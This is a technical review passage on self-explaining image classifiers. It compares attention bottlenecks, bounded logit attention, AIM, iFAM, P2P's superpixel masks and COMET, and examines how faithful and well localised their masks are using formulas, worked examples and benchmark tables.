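Lai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Spatial Attention Learning*, combine an attention map with the bottleneck objective. Their network works in five steps:

1. The first layers turn the image into a feature map.
2. A small module gives each cell an attention value, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean lies between 0 and 1.
3. The network rounds each value to the nearest of a set of anchors, which it learns during training.
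4. An encoder condenses the weighted features into a random vector z.
5. A decoder predicts the label from z.

With a for the attention values and a_q for the rounded ones, training minimises

−log q(y|z) + β · KL[ p(z|x,a_q) ‖ r(z) ] + λ_q · ‖a − a_q‖² + λ_c · ‖a − a_q‖².

The last two terms look the same, but the first moves only the anchors and the second moves only the attention values. If the anchors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a value of 0.42 is rounded to 0.5, and training then moves the value and its anchor closer together. The gradient skips the rounding step, as in the rounded variant of the Gumbel-softmax trick. Lai and colleagues set β to 0.01, λ_q to 0.4 and λ_c to 0.1.

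None of these terms penalizes the area that the map keeps. The information penalty applies to z, a list of 256 numbers with no spatial layout, so a map with high values everywhere incurs no extra penalty if the encoder later discards the extra information. Rounding doesn't penalize area either, although Lai and colleagues present it as a further restriction on information. With 50 anchors, an attention value can carry at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, but this limits only the map, not the features it multiplies. A cell with the value 0.5 still passes on all its features at half strength, and no anchor has to be zero.

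The error rates, in per cent, for versions built on VGG were:

| Dataset | VGG | Bottleneck without attention | Attention | Attention with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.77 | 4.64 | 4.28 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.62 | 22.88 | 21.56 | 20.87 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 34.64 | 23.94 | 23.73 | 21.83 |
| SVHN | 4.27 | 3.28 | 3.24 | 3.07 |

Most of the improvement over VGG appears in the second column, the bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues, which has no attention map. Some of this improvement may come from the training procedure, because Lai and colleagues took the VGG figures from earlier papers but trained the other versions themselves. Adding both attention and anchors reduces the error by a further 0.2 to 2.1 points.

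To measure interpretability, they covered part of each image and counted how often the attention map stayed similar when the prediction stayed the same. With 8 × 8-pixel colour blocks on CIFAR-10, their map stayed similar in 99.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for an earlier attention method on VGG. This measures stability, not faithfulness, since a map that was identical for every image would score 100%.

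### Bounded logit attention

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, select a subset of cells from the last feature map, just before the network averages them into one vector. Their module, BLA, gives each cell i a score gᵢ, a weighted sum of the cell's features. It then caps the scores at zero and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

ℓᵢ = min(gᵢ, 0), qᵢ = exp(θℓᵢ) / Σ exp(θℓⱼ).

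During training, the classifier receives the average of the cells weighted by q. After training, the module keeps only the cells whose capped score is zero and weights them equally, so the number of cells kept can vary from image to image. Suppose four cells have scores of 3, 1, −10 and −40, and θ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The capped scores are 0, 0, −10 and −40, and the training weights are 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.01. After training, the classifier uses only the first two cells, each with a weight of 0.5. Without the cap, the first cell would outweigh the second, and there would be no natural threshold for choosing which cells to keep.

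BLA has no sparsity term either. If every score is positive, all 49 cells get the same weight and the module has no effect. The only thing discouraging this is that the weights add up to 1, so a useful cell gains weight when others lose it. The BLA-T variant adds some pressure by dropping cells with weights of 0.02 or less during training, but it drops nothing from a completely even map, where each weight is 1/49, or about 0.0204.

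On photographs of cats and dogs, BLA reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for the same network without the module. On 120 breeds of dog, it reached 82.3%, or 82.7% with the threshold, compared with 83.6% without the module. L2X, which used the same feature map but kept a fixed number of cells, reached 97.7% on cats and dogs and 77.3% on dog breeds. On ImageNet, BLA-T reached 52.5%, compared with 46.9% for the plain network, but these were single runs with only two passes through the training data.

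A failed experiment with L2X on the cats and dogs shows why the final step from graded weights to a hard selection matters. L2X chose 8 of 49 squares of the image itself. Accuracy was 96% with graded masks but 50%, the same as guessing, with the hard masks that people were meant to read. The classifier had evidently been using what the graded masks let through. BLA's accuracy figures come from the hard selection, so they don't have this problem.

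In a study of 62 volunteers, participants compared BLA-T with Grad-CAM and chose the system they thought behaved more reasonably, which is a measure of plausibility. They chose BLA-T in 71% of comparisons and Grad-CAM in 14%.

### Binary masks at several stages

The third design, *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), is meant to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds. Some methods do this with a loss that steers attention towards annotated objects, but AIM needs only image labels. It adds a second path to an unchanged convolutional network, from the deepest stage back towards the finer ones. At each stage on this path, a small network scores every cell, and the Gumbel-softmax trick turns the scores into a mask of 0s and 1s. AIM multiplies the features by the mask, enlarges the result and adds it to the masked features of the next finer stage.

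With ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network, the deepest stage has 7 × 7 cells, the next 14 × 14 and the one after that 28 × 28. AIM adds the stages together, so it excludes a position only if every mask drops it. Two masks that each keep 25% of their cells can therefore leave up to half of the picture in use.

Each stage has its own classification loss. On the datasets with misleading backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues found that an additional area term helped:

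λ · (r − τ)²,

where r is the share of cells the mask keeps, τ is the target share and λ is 6. The target starts at 100% and falls during training to 35% or 25%, so the network learns to classify before it has to give up cells. With a target of 35%, a mask that keeps 60% costs 6 × 0.25² = 0.375. A mask that keeps 10% costs the same, so the term also penalises a small mask on a small bird.

The main tests use Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water. In training, 95% or 100% of water birds appear on water and of land birds on land. The score is the accuracy on the hardest combination, such as a water bird on land. In TravelingBirds, the backgrounds match the species in training but not in the test. The table gives accuracy first and then the share of Grad-CAM's heat that lies on the object, both in per cent:

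| Dataset | ConvNeXt-tiny | AIM, two stages, target 25% | AIM, three stages, target 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% | 81.6 / 68.3 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 90.7 / 63.0 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | 39.6 / 57.2 | 74.0 / 58.0 | 77.1 / 57.2 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 / 74.4 | 77.4 / 85.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 / 91.4 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 90.5 / 89.1 |
| Hard-ImageNet | 96.2 / 36.6 | 96.8 / 40.1 | 97.3 / 33.2 |

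Alshami and colleagues attribute the large accuracy gains on the bird datasets to better localisation. The middle column fits that explanation, but the last column doesn't, because accuracy rises on all five datasets while the heat on the object falls on four and stays the same on the fifth. On the harder version of Waterbirds, accuracy nearly doubles without any change in localisation. AIM clearly makes the classifier less dependent on the background, but the maps don't show how.

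### What a deep cell already contains

Baumhauer and colleagues call learned explanations faithful by construction, and Alshami and colleagues describe AIM as "what you see causes what you get". Both claims are true of the cells, because the classifier computes its answer from the cells that the mask keeps. But people read the map as marking places in the picture, and a cell deep in the network also contains information from outside its own place.

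A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. This field grows with every convolution, and in a vision transformer it can cover the whole image after a single attention layer. Suppose a mask keeps only one cell, over the trees behind the locomotive. If earlier layers have copied information about the large engine to the left into that cell, the classifier can still classify the image correctly even though the map shows trees. Similarly, a mask can fit a bird on water perfectly while the cells under it carry information about the water.

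Whether this happens in practice is a question for experiment, and Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, tested it directly. They trained a segmentation network to outline birds and used its masks in two ways. Early masking blacks out the background in the image before the classifier receives it. Late masking lets the classifier process the whole image and removes the background cells from the last feature map. They trained on CUB and tested on the same 200 species with new backgrounds. Accuracy in per cent was:

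| Network | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

In the frozen networks, only the final classification layer was trainable. For the frozen transformer, removing every background token at the end made no difference, so the tokens on the bird must already have contained background information. Late masking worked better in the frozen convolutional network, where it achieved most of the improvement that early masking did. After fine-tuning, it achieved only about a fifth of that improvement. Fine-tuning may have led the network to move useful background information into the cells that the mask would keep.

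The late mask is also coarser than the early one, and a cell on the bird's outline contains some background regardless of its receptive field. That could explain part of the gap in ConvNeXt, but it can hardly explain the gap in the transformer, which is larger even though the transformer's grid is much finer. When Aniraj and colleagues moved the mask in ConvNeXt-B from the last stage to the one before, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.0%, so most of the mixing had happened earlier.

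AIM's masks are late in this sense, because the ordinary network processes the whole image first. Alshami and colleagues also tried masking the network's own stages, so that later layers never received the dropped cells. This would have restricted the flow of information more strictly, but the network didn't train well. On CUB, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 84.0% with masks at two stages and from 88.8% to 72.8% with masks at three, and the masks tended to keep everything.

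For BLA, the evidence that each cell corresponds to its own position in the image is only indirect. Baumhauer and colleagues compared the cells with LIME scores for the matching 32-pixel squares of the image, computed on the network without the module. The rank correlations were 0.37 for cats and dogs, 0.47 for dog breeds and 0.37 for birds, which they take as support for drawing each cell at its own position. A close correspondence should give higher values, although noise in LIME also lowers them. They mention the alternative of spreading each cell over its whole receptive field, which would be more accurate but would often colour a large part of the image.

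### Restricting which tokens can exchange information

The most direct answer to the objection is to apply the mask before any mixing. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) does this with two vision transformers, in a system called iFAM (Inherently Faithful Attention Maps). The first transformer receives the whole image and assigns each token either to the background or to one of K parts, such as a bird's head or wing. It learns the parts from image labels and losses that favour plausible shapes. iFAM then merges the parts into one binary mask, and the second transformer classifies the image using only the tokens inside the mask.

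To keep the other tokens out, iFAM changes the attention formula in every layer of the second transformer:

softmax( QKᵀ / √D + M ) V.

QKᵀ / √D holds a score for each pair of tokens, softmax turns the scores into weights, and V holds the content that the tokens pass on. M is 0 for a pair of tokens if the mask keeps both and −∞ otherwise. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 3. Without M, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the mask drops the third token, its score becomes −∞ and its weight becomes exactly 0. The other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The mask applies in every layer, so nothing from a dropped token can reach the prediction through the second transformer.

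iFAM has no target for the share of the image it keeps. The shape losses take the place of a sparsity term, and one of them assumes that background is more common near the edges of the picture. Aniraj and colleagues switched this loss off for chest X-rays, where the assumption need not hold.

They removed components one at a time and measured accuracy on the 200 bird species with new backgrounds. They did the same on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in which training dogs are mostly outdoors and all test pictures are indoors. The MetaShift figures are for the harder of the two classes:

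| Version, with four parts unless stated | Birds, new backgrounds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Continuous instead of binary masks | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Second transformer frozen | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| One part, no shape losses | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| First transformer only, late mask | 76.0 | 75.5 |

Masking early matters far more here than making the mask binary. The system in the last row also has one fewer trainable network, but the reduced training capacity is not the main reason for the drop, because the system with a frozen second transformer is still 8 to 10 points better.

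Another experiment tests this objection by removing a misleading part of the mask, which should change the result if the mask controls what the classifier uses. When iFAM used eight parts on MetaShift, one covered indoor furnishings, which appear with cats in the training images. Removing that part, along with tokens that fitted their part badly, raised iFAM's score from 78.8% to 83.0%. The same procedure raised the late-masking system's score only from 75.5% to 76.8%.

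The contrast is stronger on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where drainage tubes indicate the diagnosis. Measured by area under the ROC curve for the hardest group, where guessing scores 50, iFAM rose from 65.9 to 69.0, while the late-masking system stayed at 48. The correction also lowered iFAM's average over all the X-rays from 92.1 to 91.1.

The guarantee covers only the second transformer. The first still receives the whole image, and its choice of tokens can carry information from the parts it hides, as Oosterhuis and colleagues showed for selectors in general. Aniraj and colleagues know of this problem and rely on the shape losses to limit it. The drop in the fourth row is consistent with the shape losses doing so, but it would also occur if the unconstrained selector kept more background. Aniraj and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would measure how well the mask's shape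 alone predicts the label.

The masks are also not exact. On the birds with new backgrounds, the overlap between mask and bird was 64% to 70% of the total area covered by either, depending on the number of parts. Some background therefore remains available to the second transformer, but the map shows it.

Two transformers also require more computation than one. Aniraj and colleagues estimate 22.8 billion operations per image if the mask keeps 30% of the tokens, compared with 17.5 billion for a single transformer.

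### Measuring what patches tell each other

One can also measure and penalize the exchange between tokens instead of blocking it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trains small vision transformers with a bottleneck on each of their 36 attention heads, the units that pass information between patches. Each update a head sends to a patch first goes through a noisy channel, and the loss adds the usual KL term for that update, weighted by β.

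When patches exchange no information, the network classifies each one separately and averages the results. It still reaches 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The receptive-field objection doesn't apply to this version, because each patch's contribution to the class score depends only on its own pixels. The explanation is exact but hard to read, because the patches of one picture often predict the equivalent of more than 50 different classes, and the overall prediction becomes clear only after averaging.

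Letting patches exchange about one nat of information for every ten patches adds 1 to 2 points, and about one nat per patch adds roughly 2 more. At β = 10, only one head transmits anything, and 99% of patches receive less than 0.5 nats. Identifying one of 100 equally likely classes takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so a typical patch in this network cannot have learned the label from the others. When a mask keeps such a patch, we can therefore infer nearly as much about that location in the image as people assume.

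The first head to become active appears to mark patches that repeat elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other positions, and the head's message grew stronger with the number of copies. All three networks trained at β = 10 developed such a head. At β = 0.01, all 36 heads transmit, and their messages are much harder to interpret.

The measurement also maps the information that each patch receives. This map can show which tokens are still local enough for a region explanation to make sense, but it is not itself a region explanation, because it shows neither where the information came from nor whether it affected the label. So far the evidence comes from one small architecture and one dataset, and the networks with the most local tokens are several points less accurate than an ordinary transformer. Each value of β also requires training a new network,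 so the method cannot measure the exchange in a classifier already in use.

### Raw attention weights

Ordinary transformers have no such bottlenecks, but they do compute attention weights, which people often display as heatmaps. A weight of 0.67 means that, in one head of one layer, a token took two thirds of its update from another token. It doesn't show what the other token contained by then, or whether later layers used the update. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) describe a dispute over such weights in language processing. Critics found that the weights disagree with other measures of importance and that very different weights can produce similar outputs. Defenders found that the original weights predict better than artificial ones made to imitate the model's decisions, which weakens the criticism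 but doesn't prove that the weights explain anything. In experiments on text, Wen and colleagues compared the weights with the mutual information between each hidden state and the output. The two rankings agreed best when a recurrent encoder was combined with additive attention, which scores each state with a small network. They agreed less well for scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use, and when weights were nearly equal their order meant little. None of the encoders tested was a transformer, so the results don't support reading a vision transformer's attention map as a region explanation.

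## Selecting superpixels with a budget set for each image: P2P

P2P (From Pixels to Perception) masks the image before the classifier receives it, so a dropped region cannot affect the prediction through neighbouring cells, as it can when a mask acts deep inside the network. The selector chooses among superpixels and keeps a larger share of the image when the classifier needs more of it.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt start from an objection to the way researchers usually pose the problem. Most earlier selectors look for the smallest pixel mask that leaves the prediction unchanged:

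minimise ‖m‖ subject to p(y|x_m) = p(y|x).

An evenly spaced pixel mask comes close to satisfying this condition and explains nothing. P2P instead maximises the probability of the correct label, with a limit τ on the share of the image it keeps, and allows only masks made of whole regions:

maximise p(y|x_m) subject to Σ m_j |R_j| / HW ≤ τ.

Here m_j is 1 if the mask keeps region j and 0 otherwise, |R_j| is the number of pixels in that region, and HW is the number of pixels in the image.

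### Scoring regions of different shapes

The regions in P2P come from SLIC, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as a form of k-means clustering on colour and position. Training does not change SLIC. Vandenhirtz and Vogt set the target to 100 segments for a 224 × 224 image, a number they chose by eye. An average superpixel then has about 500 pixels, about the area of a 22 × 22 square.

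Superpixel 17 in one image does not correspond to superpixel 17 in another, so a network with a fixed output layout cannot score superpixels directly. P2P's selector, a small segmentation network, instead scores every pixel, and P2P averages the scores within each superpixel. Suppose a superpixel lies on the edge of the locomotive, and three quarters of its pixels score 2 while the rest score −2. The average is 1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73. The selector has to keep or drop the whole superpixel, even though the pixel scores separate the locomotive from the background.

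During training, P2P uses the Gumbel-softmax trick to sample a 0 or a 1 from each region's probability. At prediction time, it keeps the regions whose probability exceeds 0.5, without sampling. P2P blacks out the other regions, and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, classifies the resulting image.

### Which regions go together

P2P models dependence between regions. It draws their scores from a Gaussian distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, then applies the logistic function to each score, so the results follow a logit-normal distribution. Two regions with positive covariance are likely to appear together in a training mask, while two with negative covariance are likely to replace each other.

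The selector doesn't predict the covariances directly. It gives each region a list of three numbers, its embedding E_j, which is again an average over the region's pixels. The covariance of two regions is the dot product of their embeddings:

Σ_jk = E_j · E_k.

This always gives a valid covariance matrix, because the variance of any weighted sum of the scores equals the squared length of the same weighted sum of embeddings, which cannot be negative. It is equivalent to drawing three random numbers per image and adding them to every region's score, weighted by that region's embedding. For example, if the front and the wheels of the locomotive both have the embedding (1, 0, 0), the sky has (−1, 0, 0), and all the means are 0, then a first random number of 1 gives the front and the wheels a probability of 0.73 each and the sky 0.27. A first random number of −1 swaps these probabilities.

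For 100 regions, the matrix has 10,000 entries. A matrix for every pair of pixels in a 224 × 224 image would have about 2.5 billion, so grouping pixels into regions makes this step feasible.

Since each embedding has three values, Vandenhirtz and Vogt display it as a colour, and related regions get similar colours. In one example, the buildings behind a street form two groups, both distinct from the street. In another, a leaf in the foreground gets a different colour from the leaves behind it, so the embeddings don't just copy the photograph's colours. They also believe that modelling these relationships improves localisation, but they report no version of P2P without the covariance, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

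### A penalty that stops at the budget

P2P calculates the expected share of the image that a mask will keep by multiplying each region's area by its probability. For an image with four regions:

| Region's share of the image | Probability of keeping it | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Total | | 29% |

With p̄ for this total, the penalty is

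−ln(1 − p̄) if p̄ > τ, and 0 otherwise.

If τ is 20%, the penalty is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If τ is 30%, it is zero. The total training loss also includes the classification loss and a small penalty on the covariances:

−ln p(y|x_m) + 10 · (area penalty) + 0.01 · ‖Σ‖₁.

At τ = 20%, the area term therefore adds 3.4 to the loss, compared with 0.69 from a classifier that gives the right label a probability of one half. Vandenhirtz and Vogt report that any large weight brings the expected share close to τ, so the user can set the share directly without tuning the weight.

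The penalty counts pixels because a penalty on the number of regions would favour large ones. In the example, the region that covers 40% of the image would add no more to that penalty than the one that covers 10%.

The limit applies to the expected share, so individual masks can exceed it. If the four draws were independent, about 27% of the training masks would keep more than 30% of the image, even though the penalty at τ = 30% is zero. At prediction time, only the first region has a probability above 0.5, so the mask keeps 10% of the image, which is less than the expected share. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the masks stay close to the expected share in both training and prediction.

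### Raising the budget until the classifier is certain

A single budget doesn't suit all images, because a distant traffic sign covers far fewer pixels than a locomotive that fills the frame. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, acknowledge this limitation in their method, COMET. They add that letting the model set the number of pixels doesn't solve the problem, because the model lowers its loss by including more pixels, many of them irrelevant background.

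P2P trains for all budgets at once. For each training image, it draws τ at random between 5% and 100% and gives the value to the selector as an input. To classify a new image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Set τ to a low value, let the selector produce a mask and run the classifier on the masked image.
2. If the highest class probability reaches the certainty δ that the user has chosen, stop.
3. Otherwise, raise τ and repeat.

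Suppose δ is 0.99 and the highest class probability is 0.60 at a budget of 5%, 0.85 at 10% and 0.995 at 15%. P2P then stops at 15% and returns that mask and its prediction. The most probable class doesn't have to match the one predicted from the whole image. If it did, the choice of mask would depend on a prediction that used the hidden pixels, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that it would then be untrue to say P2P had made its prediction at that budget.

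The P2P paper compares the procedure to a classifier that acquires more information until its prediction is certain enough. This is slightly too generous, because the selector produces a new mask for every budget. The mask at 15% need not contain the one at 10%, so a region shown at 10% can disappear at 15%. Each step also requires another run of both networks.

The required certainty has a large effect on the results. The table shows accuracy, localisation and the average share of the image kept, all in per cent:

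| Certainty δ | COCO-10 | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet (accuracy and share only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 82.91 / 54.99 / 21.44 | 87.13 / 77.97 / 15.22 | 68.70 / 48.31 |
| 0.90 | 86.61 / 52.91 / 26.51 | 91.02 / 75.77 / 18.91 | 69.82 / 56.85 |
| 0.95 | 88.15 / 51.19 / 31.26 | 92.79 / 73.73 / 22.42 | 70.12 / 63.04 |
| 0.99 | 89.53 / 47.01 / 41.71 | 94.42 / 69.25 / 30.19 | 70.23 / 72.99 |

On ImageNet-9, lowering the certainty from 0.99 to 0.80 halves the visible area and puts a larger share of it on the object, but reduces accuracy by 7.3 points. The trade-off is much less favourable on ImageNet, where P2P keeps about half the image at 0.80, and keeping nearly three quarters adds only 1.5 points.

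P2P's accuracy can also be lower than its certainty threshold δ. At δ = 0.99, it classifies 89.5% of the COCO-10 images correctly. Some images may never reach the threshold, even at the largest budget, and the classifier may be overconfident on others. The stopping rule can add to this overconfidence, because the search ends at the first budget where any class passes the threshold, even a wrong one.

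Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tested a fixed budget equal to the average share that the adaptive version keeps. Accuracy was lower, which shows that varying the budget between images helps even when the average area is the same. They note that P2P often masks little of an image when the object is hard to identify. This is sensible for accuracy, but it makes the explanation least specific for the images that users are most likely to want explained.

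### Comparison with other methods

Vandenhirtz and Vogt compared P2P with five other methods on four datasets, training each system ten times. For the other methods, they set the share of the image kept to about P2P's average: 20% for CIFAR-10, 40% for COCO-10, 50% for ImageNet and 30% for ImageNet-9. COMET dims pixels. REAL-X trains its classifier on random masks, and RB-AEM does the same with rounded random blobs, because neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. DiET adapts a copy of a trained classifier to masked images and removes unimportant pixels in rounds. B-cos is a network that outputs a weighted sum of the input values. The weights depend on the image and serve as the explanation, in place of a selection of pixels.

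The first four columns of figures show accuracy and the last two show localisation, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | COCO-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet-9 | COCO-10, localisation | ImageNet-9, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.79 | 89.36 | 71.22 | 94.45 | 25.47 (random mask) | 38.52 (random mask) |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 94.56 | 86.79 | 70.66 | 93.89 | – | – |
| DiET | 55.97 | 27.38 | 5.08 | 30.62 | 26.24 | 38.54 |
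| RB-AEM | 78.04 | 72.96 | 57.76 | 81.67 | 24.58 | 32.52 |
| REAL-X | 90.44 | 83.98 | 69.08 | 89.31 | 33.28 | 56.13 |
| B-cos | 93.80 | 84.54 | 58.34 | 92.18 | 34.57 | 53.26 |
| COMET | 94.35 | 88.43 | 70.90 | 94.12 | 36.43 | 63.73 |
| COMET, inverted mask | 95.07 | 87.98 | 69.70 | 94.27 | 22.69 | 24.23 |
| P2P | 94.45 | 89.53 | 68.70 | 94.42 | 47.01 | 69.25 |

P2P's masks lie on the object more often than any other method's. On COCO-10 and ImageNet-9, P2P is as accurate as the same classifier given whole images, and on CIFAR-10 it loses 1.3 points. It loses the most on ImageNet, 2.5 points, and falls slightly behind REAL-X there, even though it keeps half the image.

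The low scores of some other methods need care, because Zhang and colleagues had already tested the same five methods on ImageNet-9 with very different results:

| Method | Accuracy in the P2P comparison | Accuracy in the COMET comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 94.45 | 91.16 |
| COMET | 94.12 | 94.33 |
| B-cos | 92.18 | 75.21 |
| REAL-X | 89.31 | 66.13 |
| RB-AEM | 81.67 | 78.40 |
| DiET | 30.62 | 73.41 |

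Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch, while Vandenhirtz and Vogt started from a pre-trained transformer. DiET came last in one comparison and beat REAL-X by 7 points in the other. Vandenhirtz and Vogt attribute DiET's failure to a mask search that is slow and unstable on large images, and they suspect that REAL-X suffers because its frozen classifier cannot adapt to the selector's masks. Both explanations are plausible, but the second table shows that the scores also depend heavily on the set-up. P2P's lead over DiET and RB-AEM is therefore weak evidence for superpixels. Controls that show what accuracy can establish about a mask provide more useful evidence.

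### Accurate masks that select nothing

The evenly spaced mask is the simplest control. A classifier trained on images masked this way loses only 0.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet with half the pixels, and 2.6 points on COCO-10. On ImageNet it is nearly 2 points more accurate than P2P. Masking evenly is like shrinking a photograph, which removes detail but leaves every object recognisable. High accuracy with few pixels is therefore no evidence that a selector has found the regions that matter for classification.

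InfoMask shows that an information penalty does not necessarily prevent this. Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019), in *InfoMask*, developed it to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network produces an attention map, draws a random value z for each position around it and computes the mask value

m = max(0, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) − τ).

In this formula, τ is a cut-off for individual mask values, not a budget. With a cut-off of 0.5, a position with z = 1 gets a mask value of 0.23, and one with z = −1 gets exactly 0. The mask can therefore remove positions completely, but it dims the ones it keeps. The loss also includes the usual KL term for z.

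When Vandenhirtz and Vogt ran InfoMask in their own set-up, it was as accurate as P2P but placed its mask almost at random:

| Dataset | InfoMask, accuracy / localisation | P2P, accuracy / localisation | Random mask, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 94.69 / 38.55 | 94.42 / 69.25 | 38.52 |
| COCO-10 | 89.20 / 26.02 | 89.53 / 47.01 | 25.47 |

They conclude that InfoMask selects pixels almost at random and relies on the classifier being barely affected by lower resolution. The bottleneck did much better in its original use, on chest X-rays. There, 44% of the area that InfoMask marked lay inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 19% for the same kind of mask without the KL term and 11% when an L1 penalty replaced that term. InfoMask still missed about 80% of the area inside the boxes.

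One likely reason for the difference is that the original InfoMask enlarges its attention map from a coarser layer. Neighbouring pixels then tend to get similar values, which makes a fine scatter of pixels harder to produce. If so, both results support grouping pixels, but the X-ray result also suggests that the groups need not follow image content.

Pixel masks can also locate objects without grouping pixels. REAL-X and COMET select individual pixels and reach 56% and 64% localisation on ImageNet-9. The usual pixel objective therefore allows meaningless masks but doesn't always lead to them.

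### COMET and its inverted mask

COMET is P2P's closest rival in localisation, and it pursues a different aim. P2P looks for a small region that is enough for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues want the mask to include all the evidence, since a doctor who looks at a scan needs to see every tumour and not just the one that settled the diagnosis. COMET therefore adds a third network, the detector. Zhang and colleagues train the detector on whole images and then freeze it, and it tries to recognise the class from what the mask leaves out. The selector and the classifier minimise

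L_P(x_s) − 5 · L_D(x_1−s) + 100 · max(s̄ − 0.1, 0).

L_P is the classifier's loss on the selected part and L_D is the detector's loss on the remainder. The minus sign rewards the selector when the detector fails. The last term penalises an average mask value s̄ above 10%.

The detector also helps with a problem in joint training. If an untrained selector starts by highlighting backgrounds, the classifier learns to use them, which rewards the selector for keeping them. Zhang and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-9. The loss was 0.0027 when both networks used the foreground, 0.0080 when both used the background, and about 0.03 when they differed. The pair can therefore get stuck on the background, because switching only one network to the foreground raises the loss. The detector is unaffected because it has already learned from whole images, and it penalises the selector for leaving the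 object out. P2P, which has no detector, phases in its sparsity loss and lowers the Gumbel-softmax temperature during training to avoid such failures. Ellinson and colleagues also adjust their sparsity weight gradually to stabilise training.

COMET's weakness is that its continuous mask still lets the classifier use the pixels it dims. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted the mask, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on COCO-10, and it rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9. Since the inverted mask works about as well as the original, the original can hardly explain the classifier's predictions.

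COMET's own deletion test appears to contradict this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 5% of pixels from ImageNet-9 images, accuracy dropped from 94.3% to 10.6%, about the rate of guessing among nine classes. Removing 20% lowered it to 2.1%. A classifier that merely lacked evidence would still be right about 11% of the time, so the altered images must have pushed it towards wrong answers. The test therefore measures the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar holes as well as its need for the missing pixels.

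Vandenhirtz and Vogt don't make clear whether they retrained the classifier on the inverted masks for the inversion test. If they did, the result shows that a classifier can learn to use dimmed pixels, but not that COMET's original classifier does. The claim that it does rests on their insertion test on COCO-10, where COMET's highest-ranked pixels alone often failed to restore the original prediction. The two teams also used different networks and target shares, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt took COMET's loss from its published code because the version in its paper performed much worse.

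P2P does better in this insertion test, partly because its mask removes the dropped regions completely. Once the test has added all the regions that P2P kept, the classifier receives the same input as before and must give the same prediction. This confirms that nothing outside the mask reaches the classifier. How predictions recover before that point is more informative, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt found steeper curves there for P2P than for the other methods.

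### Images with a known answer

Localisation is an imperfect measure in ordinary photographs because the background can also be evidence. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest that P2P's classifier may use teddy bears and pillows to recognise beds, flowers to recognise vases, and street lights to recognise cars. On ImageNet-9, a person facing the camera may indicate a fish, presumably because people like to be photographed with their catch. Vandenhirtz and Vogt formed these hypotheses by looking at randomly chosen masks, which is a good use for a region explanation, but they didn't test them.

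The BAM datasets remove this ambiguity. Each image consists of an object from COCO pasted onto an unrelated scene. In BAM Object the label is the object, in BAM Scene it is the scene, and in neither does the rest of the picture help with the label. The object covers 22.94% of the image on average, so a random mask scores 22.94% for objects and 77.06% for scenes. Accuracy and localisation in per cent were:

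| Method | BAM Object | BAM Scene |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 31.27 / 37.78 | 55.79 / 76.63 |
| RB-AEM | 75.93 / 18.68 | 80.03 / 82.02 |
| REAL-X | 82.62 / 71.19 | 85.49 / 95.15 |
| B-cos | 86.47 / 48.23 | 91.67 / 92.99 |
| COMET | 89.33 / 82.88 | 90.94 / 98.49 |
| COMET, inverted mask | 89.58 / 28.32 | 92.07 / 77.85 |
| P2P | 88.92 / 83.02 | 91.93 / 98.18 |

P2P and COMET are practically equal in localisation on the images with pasted objects. P2P leads by 0.14 points for objects and COMET by 0.31 for scenes, both less than the variation between training runs. On the natural photographs of COCO-10, P2P led by 10.6 points. That advantage disappears in the pasted-object experiment, where localisation comes closest to measuring what the classifier relies on. Pasted objects may be easier for any selector to find, which would make the natural photographs the more demanding test. Part of P2P's lead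 on COCO-10 may also come from masks that follow object outlines more neatly, without the classifier relying on the object more.

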